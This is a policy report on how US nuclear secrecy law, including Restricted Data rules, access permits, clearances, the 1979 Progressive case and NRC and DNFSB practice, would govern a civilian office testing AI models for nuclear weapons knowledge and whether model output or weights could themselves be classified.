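The department issues access permits, a separate route for firms that need Restricted Data for civil purposes such as designing a reactor. A permit lets the holder receive certain categories of data for use in a business, trade or profession. It normally lasts two years, and the holder can't transfer it. The firm's employees still need individual clearances, which the department labels Q(X) and L(X) and which cover only the data named in the permit.

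An applicant for a permit only has to show a potential use for Confidential data in most categories, but must show a need for Secret data and explain it in detail. To apply, individuals must be US citizens and companies must be organized under US law. A permit holder gives up various claims against the government and pays the department's charges for clearances and other services. In the uranium enrichment category, the holder must also license related inventions to the government at reasonable royalties and let officials inspect its experimental equipment.

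A civilian AI office could in principle apply for a permit, because the regulation counts government agencies other than the Energy Department as eligible "persons", but it would gain very little. Permits exclude all Top Secret information and anything about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, which is most of what the office would need to test an AI model for nuclear risks. Some of the permitted categories would also be hard to get. To see Secret data on plutonium production, for example, an applicant must be working on a chemical processing plant or a similar civil facility, or providing substantial professional services to a permit holder that is. The department can waive its requirements where the law allows and the security risk is acceptable, but an AI office would be relying on an exception to a rule written for the nuclear industry.

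In its 2017 rule, the Department of Energy put the historical number of access permit holders at "very few (e.g., between zero and five)". The permit categories are dated and still include reactors for ramjets and nuclear rockets. But people can still apply. The Department of Energy's *Application for Access Permit* (2024) provides a current form, and the eCFR's *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees* still listed the security rules for permit holders in August 2026.

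### Limits on secrecy

The same regulations restrict what officials may do with their power to classify. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody may classify information as Restricted Data, or keep it classified, in order to:

- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency
- restrain competition
- delay the release of information that doesn't need protection
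- restrict circulation by choosing an improper classification level
- withhold information that concerns only the environment or the health and safety of the public or workers.

Anyone who misclassifies information knowingly, willfully or through negligence may face penalties, from a reprimand to criminal prosecution. So if a company's model did badly on a nuclear-related test, an official could not lawfully classify the score to spare the company embarrassment or to deny its rivals an advantage. That motive would be hard to prove, because the official could usually point to a plausible security reason, and most people who wanted to dispute the decision could not see the evidence.

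Under the regulation, people with access are expected to challenge a classification if they think it is wrong. Agencies must ensure that no employee suffers retribution for a challenge. Permit holders' staff have the same protection, according to the eCFR's *Review, classification and marking of classified information*.

A challenger can go directly to the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification at any time. Otherwise, the agency that receives the challenge must give an initial response within 60 days. If the response is unsatisfactory, or the agency has not answered within 180 days, the challenger can appeal to the director, and then to the head of the department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security. Other agencies can generally only interpret the existing guidance on Restricted Data, so a challenge to the guidance itself must go to the Energy Department.

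This protects a scientist who spots a mistake, but all the appeals stay inside the department that wrote the guidance, whereas an interagency panel can hear appeals about national security information. The process is also slow compared with AI development. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 three months after Opus 4.5, so a developer might replace a model before its testers could appeal against an agency's failure to respond.

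Outsiders have weaker rights. Anyone may propose that the department declassify particular information, and the department considers such proposals "on an ongoing basis", but the regulation sets no deadline for an answer.

The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made the regulations on permits, safeguarding and nuclear classification lapse after five years unless the department extended them. Many other regulations would have lapsed after one year, but the department allowed five years for these because they help it protect its staff, facilities, materials and information. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the rule on July 9 after critical comments but left an identical proposal pending.

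If the classification rules lapsed, Restricted Data would remain secret because the Atomic Energy Act makes it so. The bans on improper classification and the procedure for challenges would be at greater risk because they are in the regulation.

### The December 2025 defense act

Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved a large body of law on nuclear weapons from title 50 of the U.S. Code to title 10, where the provisions on laboratory security became chapter 605. Most of this was recodification. According to an editorial note reproduced by CustomsMobile, for example, Congress "repealed and restated" one section of title 50 in title 10. The act also amended some of the provisions it moved, including one on protecting nuclear sites from drones. Older guides to the security rules now give outdated section numbers, but the basic requirement for a background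 investigation still comes from the Atomic Energy Act.

The provision on foreign visitors matters most for hiring. It bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the non-public areas of facilities that directly support the NNSA's work at its laboratories and weapons plants. The act carried over a ban that had taken effect eight months earlier, on April 15, 2025.

The energy secretary can waive the ban for an individual by certifying to Congress, at least 30 days before the visit, that admission is in the national security interest and that the visitor will see no classified information or Restricted Data. Citizens of other countries on the department's "sensitive countries" list may enter after a background review. The ban does not stop the department from admitting lawful permanent residents of the United States, whatever their nationality.

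Under the chapter, the department's rules may extend its polygraph program, in a counterintelligence investigation, to employees and contractors who need classified information and are nationals of both the United States and another country.

### A hypothetical office of 40 people

Suppose a civilian department with no nuclear work of its own sets up a 40-person AI office. The office wants to test new models with Secret questions about weapon design. The office, its staff and all times marked "assumed" are invented.

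The office has 26 AI specialists, four scientists with nuclear training, and ten managers, lawyers and support staff. Some are federal employees and others are contractors or visiting researchers. Eleven of the AI specialists are not US citizens. Seven are permanent residents and four are on temporary visas, including two Chinese citizens.

The director would like to clear everyone so that colleagues can talk freely. The need-to-know requirement prevents this, since a lawyer who negotiates with AI companies doesn't need weapon designs. The director chooses eight people: three AI engineers to run the models, three nuclear scientists to write and grade the questions, a security officer, and a federal manager to look after the office's Restricted Data. They all need Q clearances because the questions are Secret.

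| Gate | What the office needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Managing official | An appointment by the head of the parent department | 1 month (assumed) |
| Clearances | Eight Q clearances | 6 months (assumed) |
| Training | Briefings for all eight and extra training for one classifier | 1 month after clearance (assumed) |
| Premises and computers | One secure room, with machines able to run a large model | 12 months (assumed) |
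| Foreign ownership | A check on the contractor that installs the machines | 3 months (assumed) |
| Classifying the first results | A decision from the Energy Department if no guide applies | Up to 90 days (set by regulation) |

If the office starts everything at once, its staff will be ready after seven months and its room after twelve. The first test might run in month 13, and a dispute over how to classify the score could delay the report until month 16. The office would have to do most of this work only once, so later tests would be much quicker. It could run the first test five months sooner, in month eight, by borrowing a room from an NNSA laboratory, if the laboratory had suitable computers and the developer agreed to supply a copy of the model. On these assumptions, it would be sensible to borrow a room first.

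Choosing the three engineers is harder. US clearances normally go only to citizens, with narrow exceptions, so the office can choose from 15 of its 26 AI specialists. That is more than enough people, but they may not include those most skilled at drawing out a model's full capabilities. If the office's best tester is a permanent resident from France, that person can't see the questions or the answers.

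Borrowing a laboratory's room adds another obstacle for the two Chinese citizens on visas, who normally can't enter the building. A waiver would let them enter but not work on the test, because the secretary would have to certify that they would see nothing classified. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence could enter without a waiver if the laboratory agreed, but would still lack a clearance.

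The office could divide the work instead. The 11 noncitizens could build the testing software and try it on harmless physics questions, and the three cleared engineers could then take it into the secure room. This would work well unless the software failed there. A cleared engineer could not show the logs to the colleague who wrote the software and would first have to reproduce the fault with a harmless question, but some faults might appear only with the real questions.

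A clearance also limits what the engineers can say in public. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people with access to Restricted Data must not comment on whether information in the open literature is classified or technically accurate if they suspect that it is Restricted Data. Suppose a user posts a model's instructions for building a bomb, and journalists ask experts whether they would work. The three engineers who had seen the right answers would have to decline to comment, although the office's uncleared staff could say what they thought. An AI researcher used to publishing and arguing in public might reasonably turn down the job because of this rule.

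## Can an AI model's output itself be Restricted Data?

Researchers who turn down a clearance are still subject to the law on nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act covers information based on its subject, regardless of who produced it, so it can apply to people who have never seen a government document. It probably applies to some text written by AI models too. If a commercial model explained a secret feature of a hydrogen bomb, the explanation could be Restricted Data even if the model had derived it from published physics. The closest court ruling dates from 1979 and concerns a magazine article, so much of what follows argues by analogy.

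### The "born secret" reading

The Code of Federal Regulations repeats the Act's definition of Restricted Data, which begins with "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The definition does not depend on who the author is or whether there is a human author. In 1979, government lawyers called such information "classified at birth". *‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979) quotes their explanation that Congress wanted the government to have time to assess sensitive information before anyone released it.

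The Energy Department's rules complicate this reading, because they allow only the secretary or deputy secretary to classify private work. This could mean that a private discovery is not secret until one of them classifies it, or that it is secret from the start and their decision only confirms this. New nuclear information is presumed secret until officials decide its status, which supports the second view.

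For an AI model, a lot depends on whether the information is new. If a model describes a feature of US weapons that the department has already classified, nobody needs to make a new decision about classifying it. If the model invents a way of enriching uranium that no government scientist has thought of, the secretary's role becomes important.

Training a model only on public sources does not ensure that its output is free of Restricted Data. Restricted Data stays classified after a leak, although a credible leak may prompt officials to consider declassifying it. As with national security information, officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts, and language models routinely compile public facts.

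### What the law makes a crime

Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and the section that follows it, an offense depends on what a person does and on their state of mind, so merely having Restricted Data is not a crime.

| Act | State of mind required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life imprisonment |
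| Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Reason to believe that the data will be used for either purpose | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life imprisonment |

Attempts and conspiracies count as well. An honest developer or tester has no intent to injure the country, so the main concern is the ten-year offense, which does not require intent to do harm. Prosecutors would still have to show reason to believe that the data *will* be used harmfully, not just that it could be. A researcher who asks a model for a secret in order to warn people about it does not commit the acquisition offense, because that requires intent to injure the country.

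A stricter rule, the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, applies to current and former federal employees, contractors and contractors' employees, among others. They commit an offense if they knowingly communicate Restricted Data to an unauthorized person and have reason to believe that it is Restricted Data. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone expected harm. An AI developer that sells its model to a federal agency is a contractor, so read literally, the rule covers its staff whatever the contract is for. A court might well limit the rule to people who learn secrets through government work. Staff who never saw the model's answer to a user could also argue that they did not "knowingly" communicate it.

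The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the Act, as happened in 1979.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The main precedent is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979, the magazine asked the Energy Department to check the article's technical accuracy. The department replied that the article contained Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

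Judge Warren blocked publication of the technical passages. He accepted that some of the information was already public, but found that the article also contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not. He also gave weight to the skill Morland needed to recognize which facts were relevant and to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner by steering its scientists away from dead ends, though he did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement.

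He then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its right to free speech, but later courts or legislators could correct the error. Wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He proposed mediation by a panel of five people with clearances, but the parties did not agree to it, and he issued a preliminary injunction.

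The appeal did not resolve the legal questions in the case. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that the government dropped the case after another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter about the bomb. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the entry for October 1, 1979 reads only "DISMISSED". The precedent is therefore one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts do not have to follow.

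Even so, Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, think the case shows how a court might treat an AI model that combines public facts into a new account of a nuclear weapon, and they see a high chance of liability. In their view, the judge inferred largely from the article's harmfulness that the editors had "reason to believe" it would do harm. If so, a developer would struggle to deny having such reason after warning the public that its models might soon help with nuclear weapons, as Anthropic did in October 2024.

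That seems to me to go further than the case does.

Before the editors decided to publish, officials had told them twice that the article contained Restricted Data and would help other countries. A developer whose model gives one dangerous answer among millions of conversations has had no such warning about that answer. The developer's position would be much worse if it had released the model after the NNSA tested it and reported a serious problem.

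### The laser-enrichment decision

Morland described a kind of bomb that the government had already built, but the Energy Department has also classified a private invention. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers since 1992, and the US company USEC had bought rights to develop it further in 1996. In a June 2001 notice, the department announced that the secretary had classified "certain elements" of the process as Restricted Data, without saying which.

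Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy, reported that the owners did not plan to contest the decision. It also reported that the department had reserved such decisions for its two most senior officials after public interest groups criticized the idea of classifying private work.

Secrecy News later described the case as unique, then published a correction. The director of the department's Office of Classification recalled at least one other case, which involved a similar laser technology. A former director believed the government had also treated some of a private company's laser fusion work as classified in the early 1970s. In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process, so it could advise them on classification.

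The government can make private research secret, and has done so more than once. But the 2001 notice fits the view that new private information becomes secret only when the secretary decides, because it announced a decision to classify, nine years after the work began. On the strict "born secret" reading, the developers might have been handling Restricted Data for years before anyone told the public. No court had to choose between these views, because the owners cooperated.

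The procedure worked for one process held by a few companies, but it would work badly for a model that can give a thousand different answers to the same question in an afternoon, because the secretary cannot delegate the decision. The secretary could instead classify a whole category of information, but a notice detailed enough to help developers might reveal the secret.

### Text, weights and a tester's notes

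The case for treating a model's text as Restricted Data is strongest when the text is specific and correct. A design that would never work is unlikely to pose the "undue risk" that classification requires. If a model gives ten conflicting answers and one is right, together they may reveal very little until someone who knows the secret identifies the right one.

Weights are harder to classify. The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything physical or electronic that "contains or reveals" classified information. Nobody can read a bomb design in a file of weights, but someone running the model might be able to extract one. Zhang and Henderson suggest that weights could be "born secret" if a developer publishes them and users can retrieve nuclear secrets from them. If the developer keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret.

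This would be a practical place to draw the line, but it is hard to find in the regulation. The weights file holds the same information whether or not the company adds a filter, and Zhang and Henderson themselves call safeguards added after training "fairly porous". If the weights were Restricted Data, the company's engineers would need clearances and its data centers would need government approval. Officials therefore have a reason to avoid that conclusion for a model that millions already use. They have more reason to consider it before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

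The criminal statute lists a "model" among the things that may incorporate Restricted Data, along with sketches and instruments. Congress wrote the list in the 1950s and presumably meant physical models, but it also includes "information", which is broad enough that the meaning of "model" makes no practical difference.

It also includes a "note", so it covers notes written by a private tester. These may be more sensitive than the model's answers, because a physicist who marks which answers are plausible adds knowledge that the model did not supply. The rules on secure storage and on review before publication apply to anyone who generates material that might contain Restricted Data, including a private tester. An academic working on a laptop cannot comply, because they have no approved room or computer.

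A sincere belief that the material is harmless doesn't exempt the tester from the review rules, either. In 2018 the Department of Energy stopped making its general review requirement depend on the holder's belief, which it considered unreliable. Most violators of the regulation face only administrative sanctions, which have little effect on someone without a clearance or a government job. For a private tester, the serious legal risk comes from the criminal ban on communicating the data.

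### Free-speech objections

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", which stop people before they speak. Mark and Scher argue that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. To defend one, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They take this test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met this test.

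Mark and Scher expect courts to be more tolerant of a licensing system for releasing models. Such a system would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

Mark and Scher also think that the Constitution protects some parts of an AI system more than others. Courts would probably protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write and discuss them, and a model's text as an extension of its user's speech. They doubt that courts would protect weights, which are instructions to a machine. If they are right, the government could more easily restrict weights than text, even though text is the clearer example of Restricted Data.

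Goodale, then an executive of the New York Times Company, raised a narrower objection shortly before the 1979 injunction. The Atomic Energy Act forbids people to "communicate" Restricted Data but does not mention publishing it. In the Pentagon Papers case, a judge had held that Congress treated the two as different in the Espionage Act, which has similar wording. Judge Warren rejected this argument, holding that the Atomic Energy Act covers publication in a magazine. Even if Goodale was right, his argument would give a chatbot company little help, since a private answer to one user looks more like communication than publication. It would be more useful to a developer that posts its model's weights online.

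Goodale also objected that every invention combines known facts, so the government's theory would let it claim any new idea about nuclear weapons. He added that if a magazine writer could work out the secret, many people abroad could too. Judge Warren's answer relied on the skill Morland had needed. AI weakens that answer, because a model may supply the skill to anyone who asks, and suppressing one account then achieves less. AI also increases the danger, because more people could get the account. Zhang and Henderson wonder whether governments should rely less on restricting information and intervene at later stages instead. For nuclear weapons, that would presumably mean guarding uranium and plutonium.

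Another objection is that the harm from AI is speculative. Mark and Scher concede that this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to classify AI research in general. Nuclear secrecy is easier to defend in court because everyone knows what the bomb can do. On licensing, they cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a court could apply similar reasoning to a model that might help terrorists make biological weapons.

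The Atomic Energy Act gives officials no power over AI research unrelated to nuclear energy or weapons. They could use the Act to restrict a nuclear bomb design produced by a model, but not a paper on a better way to train models. Mark and Scher find no existing authority to classify such research, and argue that Congress would have to grant it clearly because the Supreme Court now expects explicit authorization for major policies.

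Prosecutors also have a practical reason for caution, since a public trial can expose more secrets. According to Mark and Scher, even leaks involving Restricted Data often lead to charges under the Espionage Act instead. They cite Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008 for passing documents to an Israeli agent, some of which contained nuclear weapons data.

### Why testing moves into government

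Clear guidance would remove some of the uncertainty, but the Energy Department does not appear to have published any on AI output. The regulation's provisions on private information, as they stood in July 2026, do not mention AI. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set thresholds and explain to developers how to test for nuclear secrets.

Anyone may send the director of the Office of Classification a question about the rules, and the director tries to answer within 60 days. Asking about a particular transcript is riskier. Officials with access to Restricted Data cannot comment on suspected secrets, so they are unlikely to assess a model's answers for a researcher. If they do reply that the transcript is classified, the researcher will have been warned, as *The Progressive*'s editors were, and will find it harder to claim ignorance after publishing.

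Outside researchers can still test a model on open physics, or report how often it refuses suspicious requests. They cannot easily find out whether it can produce a correct weapon design, because they would be collecting text that they could not verify, store properly or safely publish. Prosecution may be unlikely, but a university's lawyers could reasonably refuse to approve the project.

Companies face much the same problem. *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) quotes Anthropic's view that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes these risks "challenging for a private company acting alone" to evaluate. Anthropic turned to the NNSA for help. Zhang and Henderson accept that private conversations with officials may work for a handful of large developers, but argue that smaller ones need a clear process. They propose that government tests cover models with published weights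 and AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research.

State governments may not be able to fill the gap. A 2024 California bill would have made developers liable for mass casualties that their models helped cause, including with nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson warn that the Atomic Energy Act may give the federal government exclusive authority over the nuclear part of such laws. If so, a state AI office that wanted to test models for nuclear secrets would need federal cooperation both to have the legal authority and to check whether the models' answers were correct.

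## How have civilian nuclear overseers worked with classified information?

Two federal bodies have long overseen nuclear work that depends on the Energy Department's secrets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants, a few of which use classified technology, and can refuse a license. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board examines safety at nuclear weapons sites but can only give advice. A civilian AI office would probably face two problems these bodies have faced: how to give people a fair hearing over documents they can't read, and what to do when the agency holding the information is slow to share it.

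### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. The civilian commission that had taken over atomic energy from the Army now had to both encourage the new industry and regulate its safety. Critics argued that no agency could do both well, since strict safety rules made the power it was promoting more expensive. By the early 1970s, many in Congress agreed.

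Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and weapons and research to a separate agency that became part of the Energy Department three years later.

The Energy Department still controls the classification of Restricted Data, so for half a century the NRC has regulated using information that another agency can withhold. A civilian AI office would be in much the same position. The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission also left the weapons sites without an outside regulator, because the department inherited them and continued to supervise itself.

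### Clearances and Safeguards Information

The NRC runs its own clearance system. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *10 CFR Part 10* sets the criteria for clearing people, and *10 CFR Part 95* covers the buildings where licensees keep classified material. The NRC can therefore decide for itself which of its staff may examine a secret process and whether a company's premises are secure enough to hold the documents.

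Much of the information the NRC protects is unclassified. Since 1980 the Atomic Energy Act has recognized Safeguards Information, which consists mainly of details about how a plant guards its nuclear material against theft and sabotage. People don't need a clearance to see it, but they must pass a background check, give their fingerprints for an FBI records search, and have a need to know. This lets the NRC share a plant's security arrangements with, for example, an opponent's engineering consultant who has no clearance.

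### Hearings with classified evidence

People who might be harmed by a proposed nuclear license can ask for a hearing before a panel of NRC judges. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special Procedures Applicable to Adjudicatory Proceedings Involving Restricted Data* (1976) sets out what happens when some of the evidence is classified. The stated aim is to protect the secrets with "minimum impairment of procedural rights". The main steps are:

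1. Each side tries to make its case without classified information, even if everyone on the other side has a clearance.
2. A party that can't avoid using it files an unclassified notice that gives the subject, the highest classification level, the stage at which the party expects to use the information, and why it matters.
3. If another interested party lacks the right clearances, the judge can reorder the hearing or suspend it while that party applies for them. The suspension normally lasts no more than 100 days.
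4. The party that offers the classified material gives everyone an unclassified statement of what is in it, "as accurately and completely as possible".
5. The judge hears from all the parties and decides whether the statement can replace the classified material. If it can, the classified material stays out of the record.
6. If it can't, the judge admits the classified material only if it is clearly relevant and its exclusion would harm a party or the public interest.
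7. At the end, the judge removes any classified material that the record can do without, and the Commission cancels the clearances it granted for the case.

A party's lawyers and the experts it needs to prepare its case can get clearances too, but only in "reasonable numbers" and for a fee. A party can also ask for classified information that nobody has introduced in the case. The Commission must refuse if the information came from another agency and that agency objects in writing. The Energy Department can therefore keep its own documents from a citizens' group even if the judge thinks the group needs them.

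In the remaining cases, the judge sees evidence that one side can't. Under the regulation, the judge must consider that side's inability to rebut the evidence when deciding how much weight to give it. The principle is sound but hard to apply, because a judge who doesn't know what the excluded side would have said has no obvious way to decide how much less weight the evidence deserves.

The NRC's hearings are normally public, and the agency withholds only the parts of a transcript that contain protected information. For sensitive unclassified material, a judge can issue a protective order, which lets a party's lawyers and experts use a document in the case but forbids them to pass it on.

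These rules may not get much use. The NRC updated some of their wording in 2023 but left in a definition of national security information that relies on a Reagan-era presidential order, which later presidents have replaced twice.

### A laser enrichment plant in Kentucky

In June 2025 the company Global Laser Enrichment completed an application that should have properly tested the rules. It proposed to build a uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, that would use the Silex laser process to recover usable uranium from waste the Energy Department stores nearby. The department classified parts of that process in 2001.

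The NRC's *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2026), published in March, set the terms for reviewing a partly classified license application. The Australian company Silex Systems owns 51% of the applicant and the Canadian company Cameco owns the rest, so the NRC had to find that a license would not be "inimical to the common defense and security". Anyone who wanted to read the classified parts needed a clearance at the right level, including opponents, their lawyers, the applicant's employees and the NRC's own staff.

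Officials at the NRC and the Energy Department would decide what was classified, and the judges could not decide those questions anew. The officials would follow two classification guides. The guide to the laser process is itself Secret Restricted Data, so an opponent without a clearance could not check whether the officials had followed it correctly.

The table shows what an outsider needed in order to see each kind of material.

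| Material | What the outsider had to show | Check on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted application and environmental statement | Nothing | None |
| Sensitive unclassified information, such as company secrets | An interest at risk, and why the public versions were not enough | None, though the NRC could require a nondisclosure agreement |
| Safeguards Information | An interest at risk, a specific objection that required the information, and access to the technical skill to use it | Background check and FBI fingerprint check, at $369 a person |
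| Classified information | A need for it in the case | A clearance at the right level |

Outsiders had 60 days from the notice to ask for a hearing, but only ten to ask for either kind of protected unclassified information, unless they had a good reason for being late. A request for Safeguards Information had to name everyone who would see it, including any expert. A local group that first learned of the plant from the notice might not have found an expert by then. The NRC's staff also had ten days to decide whether the requester had a real need for the information and was likely to qualify for a hearing. Recipients who had no secure storage of their own could read Safeguards Information at an approved location.

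Classified information was harder to get in time. The hearing rules give "parties" access to it, and an outsider becomes a party by showing a personal stake in the decision and raising at least one specific objection that the judges accept. People whose objection depended on classified information would have had to describe the objection before they could read the information. The NRC invited anyone who expected to need classified information to ask about a clearance immediately, but a clearance could easily take longer than 60 days.

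The NRC started work before it had every classified document. It accepted the application for review in August 2025 and gave the company until March 2026 to describe how it would protect classified material. The French-owned company Orano later got a similar extension for an enrichment plant in Tennessee, according to an August 2026 order (NRC, 2026).

### What the public could read and contest

The public could read a good deal. Global Laser Enrichment's *License Application for the Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility* (2025) contains redacted versions of all 13 chapters, including material on radiation protection and the company's analysis of possible accidents. The NRC also published a draft environmental impact statement in March 2026.

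Commercial confidentiality kept much of the rest from the public. Global Laser Enrichment asked the NRC to withhold seven documents containing confidential business information, including the unredacted chapters, the emergency plan, the summary of the safety analysis and the plan to pay for dismantling the plant. In June 2026, NRC staff and the company discussed the staff's questions about that safety analysis in a call closed to the public. The notice for the NRC's *Call to Discuss the GLE-PLEF Draft Responses* (2026) gives trade secrets and commercial information, not classification, as the reason for the closure.

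An environmental group was still able to write a detailed objection from public sources. On May 5, the last possible day, the Kentucky Resources Council (2026) asked for a hearing. It argued that the Energy Department had no legal authority to sell the company the depleted uranium that the plant was meant to process. It relied on a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO had called the department's authority "doubtful", but the department believed it had the authority.

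The group also raised concerns about earthquakes and pollution through Mark Donham, a member who lived 17 miles away and had chaired a citizens' board on the cleanup of an older enrichment plant at Paducah. Donham pointed out that, according to the draft environmental statement, every step except separation would resemble those at the old plant. Those other steps had released pollutants in the past. He could therefore argue about most of the new plant's local risks without knowing how the lasers worked.

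The judges rejected the request in July, along with one from a Paducah resident, Michael McVicker. According to WKMS's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026), the judges found that Donham lived more than three times as far away as anyone the NRC had previously presumed to have a stake in an enrichment case, and had not explained how contamination might travel that far. McVicker had not given a full address and telephone number. The judges also dismissed every objection in the two petitions and held that the department's authority to sell the uranium was irrelevant to the license.

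None of the reported reasons involved classified information. In this case, ordinary rules about who can bring a challenge did more than secrecy to keep opponents out, perhaps because these opponents chose objections they could support from public documents. Someone who feared that other countries might copy the laser process would have found far less public evidence to cite.

### The canceled hearing

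The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on an enrichment plant even if nobody objects. The NRC had planned for three judges to consider whether its staff had reviewed the application adequately. It had warned that the entire application, including the classified parts, might enter the record. Only the company and the NRC's staff would be parties, but state and local governments and Native American tribes could submit written statements.

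On July 13, the judges of the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board asked for a classification expert to help them. Their *Request to Commission* (2026) explains that they wanted to deal with the laser process "as openly and transparently as practicable" while protecting its secrets.

Six weeks later the Commission canceled this hearing. It had already decided that if opponents of Orano's plant won a hearing, it would not hold a second, uncontested one. The NRC's *CLI-26-12 Order* (2026) extended that approach to Paducah, reopened the case that the judges had closed in July, and declared that this case was the hearing the law required. But the judges had turned away both opponents without a hearing on their objections. The order left the Kentucky Resources Council's appeal pending. If the appeal failed, nobody would be left in the reopened case to dispute the company's evidence.

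The NRC issued the license on November 30, 2026, after a 16-month review. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the NRC's reviews of earlier enrichment plants took twice as long. The NRC's cleared staff could study the secret parts of the application, and the agency published a safety report and an environmental report. But it dropped the uncontested hearing, where judges who had not done the review would have examined the staff's work, including its work on the secret parts. The NRC did not suggest that secrecy made the hearing unworkable.

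### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The NRC can insist on seeing a company's documents because the company needs a license. The Safety Board has no such leverage over the Energy Department. Congress created it in 1988 to give the weapons sites some outside scrutiny. Its staff observe work on nuclear explosives at the Pantex Plant in Texas, for example. The board sends recommendations to the energy secretary, but the department still regulates itself.

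The Board has a strong legal right to information. Its original statute required the secretary to give it ready access to the facilities, people and information it considered necessary. It can also issue subpoenas and demand reports. Its staff hold security clearances, so the department usually can't turn them away for lacking one.

In May 2018 the department limited access in another way by issuing Order 140.1, which set new terms for dealing with the Board. Contractors run the weapons sites and employ most of the people there. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight explained in its *public comment on nuclear safety boards access to information* (2018) that the order made contractors refer the Board's questions to a department liaison and allowed them to reply only when formally told to do so.

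The order also narrowed what the Board could ask about. In its published objections, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2018) quoted a clause that excluded facilities in the department's "Hazard Category 3" or below, where an accident would do serious harm only in the immediate area. For these facilities, the Board could see only the information the department had used to choose the category. The order also defined "public health and safety" as the safety of people outside the site, which left out the workers inside.

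A single channel helps prevent contractors from giving offhand answers that might be wrong or might commit the department to a position its leaders have not approved. But it also lets the department delay or soften answers that reflect badly on it.

In September 2018, the Board's Republican and Democratic members unanimously told Congress and the energy secretary that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish the authority granted by Congress", according to Energy Communities Alliance's *Bipartisan DNFSB calls on DOE, Congress for additional hearings and collaboration* (2018). The Board's chair, Bruce Hamilton, told lawmakers that the Board could still get information, but might have to use "more tough tools that slow down the process", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 15*.

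Congress sided with the Board. In May 2019 the House Appropriations Committee asked the GAO to study the order, as ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019) reported. That December, Congress strengthened the statute by giving the Board a right to prompt and unfettered access, regardless of the hazard category the department had assigned to a facility. The department replaced the order in June 2020.

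GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), published that October, found that the 2018 order had restricted the Board's access in ways that the original statute did not. Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020) reported continuing concerns that the new version would hinder the Board's work. GAO recommended a written agreement between the two bodies, which they signed in 2022.

The Board must now tell Congress every six months about any written request for information that the secretary has denied. In January 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported no formal denials in the second half of 2025, but it raised several concerns about access, including delayed responses. Reports limited to denials would have left out these delays, because an agency can withhold a document for months without refusing to provide it.

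### Which practices suit AI

The most useful practice for AI is the unclassified statement, which gives as full an account of classified information as possible without revealing secrets. Suppose a future law let a civilian office block a model after a classified test for nuclear risks, and the developer appealed. Under rules like the NRC's, the office would have to give the developer such a statement, and a judge would decide whether it was enough for a fair argument. If not, the developer's lawyers could apply for clearances. This would be much better than telling the developer only that the model had failed.

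This would be harder to do well than it was at Paducah. The secret there concerned how one part of the plant worked, and residents could discuss earthquakes and air pollution without knowing it. In a dispute over a test of an AI model's nuclear weapons knowledge, whether the model's answers were right would often be both the secret and the point in dispute. An unclassified statement could include the finding that the model correctly answered most of the questions on one stage of weapon design, but the developer could not dispute that finding without the questions and the answer key.

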